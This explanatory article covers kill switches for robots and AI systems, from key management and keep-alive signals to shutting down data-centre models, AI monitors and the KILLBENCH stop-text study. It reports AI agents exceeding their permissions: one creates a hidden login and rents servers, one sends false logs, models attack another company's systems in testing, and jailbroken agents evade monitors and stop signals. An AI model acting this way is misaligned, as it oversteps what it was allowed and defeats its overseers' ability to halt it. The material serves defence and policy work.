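China is planning nine mandatory standards for humanoids in addition to the six national standards that take effect in April. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the nine, an ethics standard the industry ministry proposed on 2 December 2026, would require a one-touch control for a humanoid's emotional mode. This control is easy to mistake for a kill switch, but it applies only to the emotional mode. The ministry wants to limit what it calls excessive emotional companionship, particularly in home care, elderly care and childcare. The public can comment until 9 December.

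Such a switch would change how the robot talks and behaves towards its user, but would not stop its movements. A care robot lifting someone out of bed could leave its emotional mode and still finish the lift, whereas a badly designed motion stop could make it drop the person. Requirements for stopping movement would fit more naturally in the mechanical safety standard, one of the other eight planned.

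### What a supervisor must be able to do under EU law

Section 3.2.4 of Annex III to the EU's Machinery Regulation sets out a supervisor's remote powers over autonomous mobile machinery, which carries out its essential safety functions without constant help from an operator. This can include warehouse robots and walking humanoids. The regulation excludes road vehicles, aircraft and military machines, so it does not cover robotaxis or most drones.

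Where such a function is relevant, it must let the supervisor receive information from the machine and stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state, but do nothing else. A supervisor can therefore move a robot out of a doorway but cannot use this function to take over its work. If the laboratory arm were on a wheeled base and stopped while holding a flask, putting the flask down would have to be part of how the machine itself reaches a safe state.

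The regulation describes this supervision as "non permanent", so the supervisor can rely on the machines' alerts instead of watching them constantly. Section 3.2.4 sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise, so a backlog like Waymo's in San Francisco is possible.

The supervisor may act only while the machine's protective devices are working. This rule is sensible for a remote start, because a robot with a broken scanner should not set off, but it makes little sense for a remote stop, because the broken scanner may be the reason to stop. The machine's own safety functions have to take over when the supervisor may not act, as they do when the supervisor cannot see the machine, and they must work even while a supervisor is giving orders. The machine must also work in an enclosed, protected zone or be able to detect people and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment shows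 that both are needed.

A July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moves the main technical requirements for machines that use AI for safety functions from the EU's AI Act into the Machinery Regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission must add these requirements through further legislation that applies by 2 August 2028.

The amendment (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*) requires the new rules to reflect a part of the AI Act that includes its article on human oversight. Under that article, people must be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Commission will have to word the rule for machines so that it also works for a robot that needs power to stay upright.

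## Getting stop signals through and keeping false ones out

A supervisor can stop a robot remotely only if the signal reaches it, and the robot has to ignore signals from anyone not authorized to stop it. A stronger transmitter helps the signal get through, but it doesn't stop forgeries, because a forger can buy one too. Verifying the sender keeps forged signals out, though it can also make a robot reject a genuine command.

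### Dead zones, congestion and jamming

Metal and concrete weaken radio signals, so a warehouse robot may lose contact behind steel shelving and a delivery robot may lose it in an underpass. Operators can look for these dead zones by sending a robot around the site and recording signal strength. They can then add antennas or keep robots out of the dead zones. These measurements go out of date when someone moves the shelving.

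Other traffic on the link can delay a stop command. If the command has to wait behind one megabyte of map data on a link that carries eight megabits per second, it arrives a second late, and a robot walking at 1.5 metres per second travels another 1.5 metres. The operator can set up the network to send stop commands ahead of all other traffic, but that doesn't help if the neighbours' Wi-Fi is crowding the same frequency.

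A jammer transmits noise on the robot's frequency so that the receiver cannot decode the message. In open space, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer 10 metres from a robot can match the strength of a signal from a control station 100 metres away with a hundredth of the station's power. Radios that hop between frequencies force the jammer to cover a wider band, which takes more power, but a strong enough jammer can block any radio link.

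Jamming blocks the stop command to a robot that waits for one, and it causes a false stop in a robot that needs a keep-alive signal to keep running. If a robot can safely stand still, a false stop is usually less harmful than a missed one.

### How often a keep-alive robot halts by mistake

Even without a jammer, a keep-alive robot sometimes halts because the link has lost a few messages. When losses are rare and independent of each other, a simple formula gives the approximate rate:

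false stops per hour = messages per hour × (share of messages lost)^(losses in a row that trigger a halt)

A robot that is sent ten messages a second, loses 1 percent of them and halts after five losses in a row has about 3.6 false stops per million hours. That is roughly one every thirty years for a single robot, but a fleet of 10,000 would have one about every 28 hours.

If the link loses 10 percent of messages, each robot halts about once every three hours, and a robot somewhere in the fleet halts roughly every second. Ten times as many lost messages cause almost 100,000 times as many false stops, because the formula raises the loss rate to the fifth power.

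Waiting for ten losses in a row instead of five would bring the false-stop rate at 10 percent loss back to about 3 per million hours. But a robot that has really lost contact would then run for a full second before braking, instead of half a second. Sending 20 messages a second and halting after ten losses keeps the half-second limit and gives only about 6 or 7 false stops per million hours. However, this doubles the traffic, which can make a congested link worse.

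### Outages that halt a whole fleet

These figures assume independent losses, but real losses come in bursts. Suppose a link works perfectly except for a one-second outage every 100 seconds. It still loses only 1 percent of its messages, but it loses ten at a time, so the robot halts 36 times an hour instead of once in thirty years. Sending more messages doesn't help, because the outage blocks them all. An engineer setting the time limit therefore needs to know how long outages last, not just the average loss rate.

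Robots in a fleet also share equipment, so one failure can stop many of them at once. With 1 percent random loss, the fleet of 10,000 would have about 310 false stops in a year, spread over many days and places. But if the server that sends the keep-alive signal fails for one second, all 10,000 robots halt together. If ten people are on duty and each robot takes one person two minutes to check and restart, the last robot waits about 33 hours. A lost connection to a central system may also explain why about a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped together in Wuhan.

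An operator can limit the damage by giving each site its own server, so that a server failure halts only that site, not the whole fleet. The operator can also give each robot two links, such as Wi-Fi and a mobile network, and have it halt only when it loses both. As with the two channels of a stop circuit, this helps only if the links fail for different reasons, so they should not share a server or a power supply.

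### Recognising a genuine command

The address and error-detection codes in ordinary wireless controls guard against accidents, but a forger can copy both. A digital signature is much harder to forge. The keyholder, meaning the person or body whose credential a stop requires, has two mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The keyholder's equipment uses the private key to calculate a signature from the text of the command, and the robot checks the signature with the public key. If anyone changes a single character of the command, the check fails. A thief who takes a robot apart can read its public key but cannot sign commands with it.

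Encryption alone protects a stop command less well than a signature does. It hides the message's contents, but with some methods an attacker can flip bits in the encrypted message without being able to read it, and the receiver may not notice. Stop commands rarely need to be secret, so sending one openly with a signature is safer than encrypting it without one.

A signature doesn't show that a message is new. An attacker could record a genuine stop command on Monday and transmit it again on Tuesday, with its valid signature. There are several defences against such a replay:

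- The sender can number each command, and the robot can refuse any number that is not higher than the last one it accepted. The robot must then remember that number even after losing power.
- The sender can add the time, and the robot can refuse old messages. This also catches genuine messages that an attacker has held back and delivered late, but a robot whose clock is wrong may refuse a real stop.
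- The robot can send a random number, known as a challenge, and accept only an answer that includes it. This needs a working link in both directions and takes extra time, so it suits a restart better than an urgent stop.

Replayed keep-alive messages do the opposite damage to replayed stop commands, because they keep a robot running after its supervisor has withdrawn permission. The designer has to plan for both kinds of attack:

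| Attack | Robot that waits for a stop command | Robot that needs a keep-alive signal |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Missed stop | False stop |
| Forging or replaying messages | False stop | Missed stop |

### Storing and replacing keys

Some systems give the sender and the robot the same secret key instead of using signatures. This is simpler and faster, but anyone who extracts the key from a robot can send commands. Suppose each of 10,000 robots has a one in 10,000 chance per year of having its key stolen. If they all share one key, a thief has a 63 percent chance each year of gaining control of the whole fleet. If each robot has its own key, the thief gains control of one robot a year on average.

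Signatures move the risk to the control centre, where a single break-in might expose the private keys for every machine. The usual protection is a separate hardware device that signs commands but never releases the keys. An intruder in the control centre's computers can't copy the keys but may still get the device to sign false stops. The device should therefore record every command and limit how many it signs per minute, and it may also require more than one person's approval. A rate limit would have slowed the former employee who disabled cars in Austin. It would also slow a legitimate emergency stop of the whole fleet, so the operator may want a separate key for that purpose, stored elsewhere.

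An operator will eventually have to replace a lost or stolen key. One method is to keep a master key offline and use it only to sign messages that announce new keys and cancel old ones. A robot in a dead zone misses the announcement and keeps accepting the thief's commands until it is back in contact. Cancelling a key too early can be just as harmful, because a robot that hasn't yet received the new key will reject its rightful supervisor's commands. An emergency stop button on the robot should work without a key, since a bystander won't have one.

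### How rocket ranges protect the destruct command

Launch sites have dealt with both problems for decades. A rocket that veers off course can fall on a town, so American ranges require a flight termination system. The system ends the flight, for example by destroying the rocket or cutting its thrust, so a false command can destroy a working rocket.

The FAA's *Command control system requirements* (2008), rules from the US aviation regulator for commercial launches, set a target for each kind of error. The ground equipment had to have a predicted reliability of 99.9 percent, and the chance of transmitting an undesired command during a flight had to be less than one in ten million. The reliability target could be looser because a failure to transmit matters only if the rocket has already gone astray. If one rocket in 50 did so, a system that just met the target would miss a necessary stop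 about once in 50,000 flights. The regulator now sets its requirements in a newer part of its rules.

Much of the FAA text covered how the destruct command reached the rocket. It required that no single fault could block the command or send one by mistake, and that a backup transmitter take over automatically if the first one weakened or drifted off frequency. Destruct commands had priority over all other commands. In normal conditions, the signal at the rocket had to be about 16 times as strong as the receiver needed, and in the worst conditions, four times as strong. Before each launch, the crew had to transmit a test signal through the whole system as close to the time of flight as practical.

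One rule dealt with both delivery and authenticity. The ground station transmits a steady carrier wave during the flight, and the rocket's receiver tends to lock on to the strongest signal. If the carrier stopped while the crew switched transmitters, someone else's transmitter could capture the receiver, so the rule required the gap to be too short for that to happen. This protection works for a rocket high above a powerful ground station, but it would work badly for a warehouse robot, because an attacker can get closer to the robot than its own transmitter is.

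The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which American military ranges and NASA use, also allows a keep-alive design called a "fail-safe". When it is switched on, the vehicle ends its own flight if the radio tone disappears or the voltage drops too low. To prevent false stops, engineers can link the fail-safes of the two receivers on board. As long as one receiver works normally, it sends the other a signal that blocks the automatic termination, so the flight ends automatically only if both detect a problem. The fail-safe must never interfere with a termination command from the ground. A robot with two radios could use the same logic, stopping for lost contact only when both radios lose it but obeying a genuine stop command from either.

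The council also wants ground staff to be able to spot problems early, so the vehicle reports the signal strength at each receiver, the state of the fail-safe and the condition of the batteries. It sends continuously varying measurements at least 100 times a second. The range's safety staff operate the controls, and the company or agency flying the vehicle may not activate the system without their approval.

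Strong authentication came late to flight termination systems. *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011) describes a standard system that triggered a termination with a simple sequence of three radio tones, and another that used a more elaborate pattern but no encryption. In March 1999 an Air Force Global Hawk, a large unmanned aircraft, crashed after it received a termination signal that staff at another range were testing on the same frequency. A Strategic Target System rocket was also terminated inadvertently in November 2001.

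These accidents led to a new system with encrypted digital messages and error correction, which lets a receiver repair a slightly damaged message. The study that chose its technology began in April 2000, and the first flight with production equipment took place in July 2010. By March 2011 the system had completed about 80 ground and flight operations without a failure, according to Tow. With the usual 95 percent confidence, 80 successes rule out only failure rates above about 4 percent. No affordable number of launches could confirm a target failure rate of one in ten million, so engineers have to rely on analysis and tests of the parts.

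The encryption method, Triple DES, is now outdated, and US federal standards stopped allowing it for new encryption at the end of 2023. A robot in service for 15 years may likewise need a new encryption method as well as new keys. The 2025 range standard still covers both simple tone receivers and encrypted ones.

Some rockets no longer depend on a command from the ground to end a flight. Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* explains that a range officer may have only 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide, which can lead to the needless loss of a rocket. An autonomous unit on board instead ends the flight if the rocket's position breaks rules that people set before launch. Mobility Engineering reports that all vehicles launching from federal ranges would need such a unit from 2025. However, the Range Commanders Council lets the unit replace the ground command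 only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range.

An autonomous unit doesn't rely on a destruct command that an attacker could jam or forge, but it needs reliable position data. The council therefore requires at least two independent tracking sources, with gaps of no more than three seconds. If the unit replaces the ground command completely, nobody can stop the rocket for a reason its programmers didn't foresee.

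### Unitree's robots

Unitree, a Chinese company that makes comparatively cheap four-legged and humanoid robots, has sold machines with several of the weaknesses that good key management prevents. The first was the Go1, a robot dog for consumers. NIST's *CVE-2025-2894 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, describes an undocumented remote-access service that could give the manufacturer, and anyone else with the right key, complete control of the robot. Unitree had not told Go1 owners about this service, whereas Ruter knew that its Yutong bus had a mobile connection.

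Two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, found the service while examining their own robots, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). Outsiders could see where Go1 robots were and, if a robot was online, watch through its cameras without logging in. They could also control it fully if the owner had kept the default password. Robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon may have been exposed at some point.

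Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained the management key for an outside company's connection service. Its account confirms how much depended on that one key. Unitree said that it had shut the service down, that its newer models had a more secure version, and that many robots on the market had similar services. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, called the flaw intentional. Makris could not tell whether it was deliberate or careless.

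In September 2025 the same researchers disclosed a flaw in four newer models, the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoids G1 and H1. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that someone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, and that an infected robot could infect others nearby. An intruder could shut the robot down, stop its main computer from responding to its owner, or block software updates, including the one meant to fix the flaw. An independent stop circuit would still let the owner halt the robot if the circuit's receiver didn't rely on the same keys.

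The design fault was that every Go2 used the same key in every session, according to *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025). The robot issued no fresh challenge and had no secret of its own, so someone who could get into one Go2 could get into any other. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) found a related problem in the G1. Any program on the robot could read the private key that the robot used to identify itself to Unitree's servers, and all units had the same credentials. Storing the key in a protected chip would have kept other programs from reading it, and separate credentials would have limited the damage from a stolen key to one robot.

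Makris and Finisterre had first contacted Unitree in May 2025 and went public after the company stopped replying in July, according to IEEE Spectrum. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to users soon. An update can close such a hole only on the robots that install it. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robots, found that Unitree had not consistently carried security improvements from one generation to the next.

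Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable, so Unitree's record doesn't prove that its competitors are safer. He advised owners to connect the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and to switch off Bluetooth. Owners who do this lose any remote stop that depends on the internet and need another way to halt the robot from a distance.

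### The American listing of foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a national security risk. New models on the list cannot get the FCC approval that most electronic devices need before companies may import or sell them. An FCC fact sheet (2026) quotes security agencies' warning that hostile actors could use data from the robots "to remotely commandeer" them. On the same day the FCC also listed foreign-made power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, and the agencies warned explicitly that foreign firms could turn these off.

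The definition covers mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station, and have sensors, a network connection and software for functions such as navigation. They must also operate at a distance from a human operator or supervisor. The definition includes humanoids and robot dogs, and apparently many robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). It excludes connected cars, fixed robot arms and medical devices. Drones have had a separate entry on the list since December 2025.

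Under the listing, owners can keep their existing robots, and shops can keep selling models that the FCC has already approved, including any approved Go2 or G1. The federal government may still buy listed robots. Makers can apply to the Department of War for an exemption. Until at least 1 January 2029, according to Cooley, approved models may receive software updates that protect users. If the FCC doesn't extend that date, manufacturers may find it harder to fix flaws or replace stolen keys in robots that Americans already own.

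The FCC (2026) states in its formal notice that the rule identifies robots by where they are made, not by which company makes them. This addresses the fear that a foreign government could pressure a factory or supplier, but it is a poor test of how well a robot checks its commands. An American-made robot that shares one key with its whole fleet could pass, while a foreign-made robot with its own key in protected hardware would need an exemption. The information Cooley lists for exemption requests covers ownership, components and plans to move production to the United States, none of which directly concerns the security of the stop signal.

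A milder rule would let companies import robots but require them to keep the data in the United States. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?* argues that this would not be enough, because it would reduce only the risk from data that robots send abroad. The think tank also worries about attacks by the robots themselves and considers the case for restrictions strongest for humanoids and four-legged robots. Its argument is sound for commands, because a robot that stores all its data in the United States may still accept commands from abroad.

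### Robots steered from the cloud and robots with a model on board

The listing may encourage companies to run AI models on or near the robot instead of in a distant data centre, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026), which summarises an article in The Robot Report. Motor control and safety supervision already run locally, so the change would affect tasks such as interpreting instructions and deciding what to do next. Le Fil Robotique cautions that the argument describes a trend and that there are no figures on how many companies have switched. Companies already had reasons to prefer local models, which respond faster and keep working when the network fails.

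An on-board model doesn't exempt a robot from the listing, because the definition covers software that runs locally or remotely, including an AI model's numerical weights, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). The incentive to switch to on-board models is therefore indirect and comes mainly from buyers who don't want their data to leave the building or their robots to depend on someone else's servers.

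A robot steered from the cloud loses its guidance when someone cuts the link, because the model that chooses its next action can no longer reach it. The connection therefore works like a keep-alive signal, even if nobody designed it as one. Once the link is cut, the robot's local software may bring it to a safe state, or may first finish the last instruction it received. Cutting the link is thus an unreliable kill switch unless the manufacturer has programmed and tested a safe stop.

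A robot that runs its model on board can keep working after it loses its network connection. This protects its owner against network failures and makes the owner less dependent on a manufacturer that might withdraw its service. However, a stop command sent over the lost connection won't arrive, and the robot may continue a dangerous task. Running the model on board also doesn't rule out unauthorized access, because the robot can still have a hidden remote-access service like the Go1's.

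To restore control, the designer can require a keep-alive signal and have the independent stop circuit halt the robot when the signal is lost, so that the on-board model cannot keep it running. The time limit needs to suit the work. A robot beside people may have to stop after half a second without a signal, but a farm robot that crosses dead zones would get little done with that limit.

The farm robot could instead carry a signed permit that lasts ten minutes and renew it every minute. Outages of up to about nine minutes would then not cause a false stop. But if the link failed just after a renewal, a robot that had become dangerous could keep working for almost ten minutes, so people nearby would still need an emergency stop button or a short-range radio stop.

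If a fleet of robots relies on one model in a data centre, shutting down the model cuts off guidance to all of them at once. But if each robot runs its own copy, the stop signal has to reach every robot, because shutting down the data centre leaves the copies running.

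## Shutting down AI models that run in data centres

An AI model in a data centre is a file of numbers, called weights, that a company loads into the memory of specialised chips. A popular model runs as many copies at once, and each copy answers many users. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), companies can turn off individual servers, but the strongest systems run across many computers, so no single switch turns them off.

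Many of these copies power agents. An agent combines a model with a program, often called a harness, that lets the model use tools. The harness sends the model a task, carries out the action requested in the reply (such as opening a web page, running a command or placing an order), sends back the result and waits for the next reply. Without a reply, the harness has no next step, so the link to the model works like a keep-alive signal for the agent. Programs the agent has already started don't need that link and keep running.

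Someone who wants to halt an AI system can stop the running copies, block users' access to them, revoke an agent's tools and accounts, disconnect the network, disable the chips or cut the building's power.

### Who can switch off what

Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), call these places "intervention levels". Each level has an owner who can operate the switch and allows both narrow and broad actions. The table applies their scheme to the six levels above.

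| Level | Who holds the control | Narrow action | Broad action | What else the broad action stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running copies | The company that runs the model | End one request or session | Shut down every copy | All other customers' work with the model |
| Users' access | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | Block one customer | Close the model to everyone | Every product built on the model |
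| Tools and accounts | The agent's user, and the services it logs in to | Cancel one login | Freeze all the user's accounts | Staff and ordinary software on the same accounts |
| Network | The data centre's operator and internet providers | Block one address | Disconnect the whole site | Websites, backups and remote maintenance |
| Chips | The data centre's operator | Disconnect one chip | Switch off every AI chip on the site | Other customers' computing jobs |
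| Power | The operator inside, the electricity company outside | Switch off one rack of servers | Cut off the building | Everything in it, including cooling |

Narrow actions do less damage but require more knowledge. To block one customer, the company must know which customer is responsible. Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to look for the least disruptive action that will halt the incident, and to decide how they will check that it worked. If a criminal is using a commercial model, blocking an address or an account may be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its owner noticing may require several broad actions by different companies.

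In June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic cut off every customer, including Americans, to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It presumably had no quick way to tell which users were American. Amazon's cloud business also sold access to the models, so Anthropic needed its help to shut them off. Amazon said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

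Disconnecting a data centre from the grid may not immediately shut down the AI models running there, because backup generators can keep the servers on. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) report in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that backup power kept data centres running in two recent events that cut their connection to the grid. An electricity company could disconnect a building and see no effect until the generators ran out of fuel. Staff inside could shut down the generators too, but if they are willing to help, they could switch off just the relevant servers instead. Colgan and colleagues rank grid disconnection last of six responses because it is the costliest and least precise.

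### An agent in a hired cloud account

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to manage its stock. The agent runs in a cloud account that the wholesaler rents, and it uses another company's model over the internet. By the time an employee sees the bill at 3 a.m. one night, the agent has rented 40 powerful servers to improve its sales forecasts, scheduled a job that reorders goods every hour, and created a second login for itself.

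The employee first ends the agent's session. Commercial tools for this already exist. Axios reports that MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

Ending an AI agent's session stops it from making further decisions, but not the work it has already started. For example, if the agent has set up an hourly job that orders goods, the cloud's scheduler will keep running the job and placing orders. Suppliers will still ship the goods in orders they have received. If the agent was also using 40 servers at 3 dollars an hour each, they will keep calculating, at a cost of 2,880 dollars a day.

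Next, the employee cancels the agent's login. The scheduled job may use different credentials, and temporary credentials often stay valid until they expire, which can take hours. The second login still works too, because the employee doesn't know about it. Colgan and colleagues give such unknown logins as the main reason that cancelling credentials can fail, and note that agents have already acquired accounts their operators didn't know about.

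The wholesaler can then ask the cloud company to freeze the whole account. This stops the servers and the hourly job, but it also takes down the wholesaler's online shop if the shop runs in the same account. If the agent had run in a separate account with a spending limit, the freeze would not have affected anything else.

Action at the other levels would help less. The model's developer could block the wholesaler, but the servers would keep running. Cutting the data centre's power would stop the servers, but it would also stop those of thousands of unrelated customers. The cloud company's software is designed to survive such failures, so it might restart the hourly job at another site.

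After everything has stopped, the wholesaler must still cancel orders, restore altered records, close the second login and change every password the agent could read. It should copy the servers' disks before deleting anything, since they may hold the only record of what the agent did. If the agent was halfway through updating a price list, some prices will be new and others old. The agent therefore needs an approved way to end an interrupted task, as a robot carrying acid does.

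The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, lists interruptibility as one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Three of the others would have helped the wholesaler. "Least privilege" means giving an agent only the permissions it needs, which could have kept it from renting servers or creating logins. A "traceable identity" would have let the wholesaler tell the agent's orders from those of its staff, and "auditability" would have given it a list of actions to reverse.

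The consensus also finds that responsibility for agents is spread across developers, the companies that deploy them, cloud providers and open-source projects, and that no single actor can ensure an agent's safety. The wholesaler, the cloud company and the model's developer each had some of the shutdown controls, and none could have stopped everything alone. Interruptibility also requires that the agent not tamper with these controls, which depends on the model rather than the account.

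### Raising the alarm

In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during internal testing, and days later two members of Congress introduced a bill to make kill switches mandatory, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*.

Axios reports that OpenAI has since changed its procedure. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. The staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In that time, an agent that acts every five seconds can take 360 actions. OpenAI wants to fully automate the shutdown for severe cases.

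An automatic stop depends on the monitor detecting the problem. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight every time. The evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

### Downloaded weights and copies in several countries

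A developer can shut down only the copies of a model that it controls. Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone with suitable chips can download and run. The developer cannot block access to those copies or switch off the servers they run on. Bengio and colleagues say that releasing weights is irreversible and that the safeguards in such models are relatively easy to remove. They estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. They also say that open weights have benefits for research and customisation.

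A developer can lose control of a closed model too. In a scenario by Colgan and colleagues, a developer licenses the model's weights to a mid-sized firm, which builds an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, while sending the firm false logs. The licence limits what the firm may build but gives the developer no way to stop the agent. The data centre's operator could shut the agent down, but if the operator refuses, a court order takes time. Such operators are also hard to keep track of, because running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so the sites that can do it are more numerous, smaller and less visible.

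Copies in several countries are harder to shut down in time. If 20 operators each have a 95 percent chance of acting in time, independently, the chance that all of them do is only 36 percent. One surviving copy may be enough to undo the shutdown. If it could find enough chips for the number of copies to double every hour, there would be about a thousand after ten hours. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that can move faster than people can find it and order a shutdown.

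The hardest case is a system whose location nobody knows. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests that investigators could start with the internet address from which the system acts. The address may lead to a data centre, where a shutdown is fairly simple, or to a hacked home computer that only passes on the traffic. If many copies run on personal computers, Barnett and colleagues think that finding them all could be effectively impossible. Attribution was also a central problem in a RAND exercise in which participants played US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue agents (RAND, *Infinite Potential*).

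Authorities can still limit what a hidden system does. Barnett and colleagues propose identity checks at cloud companies, online banks and freelance work platforms to make it harder for an AI to rent chips or hire people. They also want fail-safes in stock markets and power grids to keep one failure from causing others. They judge that governments could use existing technology to restrict the release of dangerous model weights in the first place. Models that run only on particular hardware would offer more control after a leak, but Barnett and colleagues consider that technology far from ready.

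### Text that tells an agent to stop

An agent that nobody can locate may still visit websites, and a website's owner could use text on the site to order malicious agents to halt. Lee and colleagues built KILLBENCH to test whether this works.

They gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests, such as to collect personal data, harass someone or scan a site for weaknesses. Each request used one of ten known tricks for getting past a model's refusals. The agents ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4, Qwen3.6 and a version of Qwen3.5 without its safety training. The researchers put the stop text on the second page of every visit and counted a visit as a success if the agent halted when it first encountered the text, before doing anything harmful.

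Without any stop text, GPT-5.2 completed 38 percent of the tasks and Gemma4 completed more than 99 percent. The researchers then tested four kinds of stop text, excluding agents that had already refused on their own. They also measured how each text affected legitimate agents using GPT-5.2.

| Text on the page | Malicious agents halted, on average | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
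| Hidden text chosen by an automated search | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning that cites real statutes | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Character string optimised on a small model | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The averages combine very different results. The text from the automated search halted 98 percent of the agents that used Grok-4.3 and could see images of the pages. Across all four texts, the average was 46 percent for GPT-5.2 and 9 percent for Gemma4.

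A malicious user can also tell an agent in advance to ignore stop signals on web pages. When the researchers did this, the search-chosen text halted only 16 percent of agents and the handwritten command 8 percent. Among agents running on models with their safety training removed, the legal warning halted almost none, but the search-chosen text still halted 39 percent. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model still treats this text as a message from its developer.

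The false stops are at least as serious. The handwritten command stopped legitimate agents almost every time, and even the search-chosen text reduced their successes by nearly three-quarters. The text is unsigned, so anyone who can write on a page, perhaps in a product review, could stop other people's agents. Lee and colleagues recommend placing it only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments. In the longer term, they want sites to have an authenticated channel for specifying what agents may do.

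Real success rates would probably be lower than these, because every agent in the test received the text unless it had already refused, whereas a real agent might never open the page. The researchers ran each combination only once because of the cost, tested only agents that browse the web, and did not measure whether the agents that carried on caused harm.

### A keep-alive signal in every chip

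Every model needs chips to run, including a downloaded one whose owner ignores all requests to stop. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests making each data-centre chip depend on a keep-alive signal. Nitzberg told Hall that the system would not operate unless a message arrived from the authorities every minute.

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security similarly proposed chips that run only with a valid "operating license". HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes another proposal from that year, in which a second processor beside the main one would hold a cryptographic certificate that a regulator might have to renew periodically. The chip could disable itself if someone tried to tamper with it.

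The main attraction of a remote kill switch is that the authorities could stop a chip without physical access to it. They would still need to know which chip was running the dangerous model, or they would have to stop a large group of chips and whatever else those chips were doing.

As with robots, a time limit can halt chips needlessly when messages get lost. Sending each of a data centre's 100,000 chips one message a minute would take 144 million messages a day. If one message in a million got lost and a chip halted after one missed message, 144 chips would halt every day. When thousands of chips train a model together, one halted chip can interrupt them all. Halting a chip only after three missed messages in a row would almost eliminate these random stops and would delay a necessary stop by about two minutes.

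Attackers could stop much of the world's AI computing by knocking the server that sends the messages offline, or keep forbidden chips running by stealing its signing key. Letting chips accept messages from any of several independent bodies would protect against an outage, but all of those bodies would then have to withhold their messages to stop a chip.

In August 2025, Nvidia, whose chips run many of the largest models, published a statement opposing kill switches in chips, arguing that they would help hackers and hostile actors. It also rejected the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe function, because that is optional software the user controls. Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing kill switches, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can switch off. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) makes the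 same point about foreign customers, and adds that American politicians would be outraged if a foreign government tried this with products used in the United States.

Europeans saw how such political pressure could work in June 2026, when a US order cut off their access to Anthropic's two models. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, Reiners (2026) calls their fears overblown, describing the order as a hasty response to an alleged jailbreak and arguing that Washington has less self-destructive ways to put pressure on its allies. But the European Union has asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models and received no promise. The June order affected two models, but a chip-level switch would give Washington much more leverage because it could also stop a European model that runs on American chips in a European data centre.

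Such fears can also make the switch less effective. Reiners expects Europeans to find Chinese models with downloadable weights hard to resist, partly because they are cheap and perform comparably. Nobody can withdraw those models from their users, for good or bad reasons. Buyers might likewise turn to chips without the signal, so the Center for a New American Security suggests that countries coordinate to put the mechanism in all advanced chips, according to Axios. Most chips already in use would still lack it. Barnett and colleagues give controls inside chips their lowest grade for readiness, but they see no technical obstacle to controls at the level of the data centre.

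### Last resorts against an AI that has spread worldwide

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three options the United States could carry out alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity.

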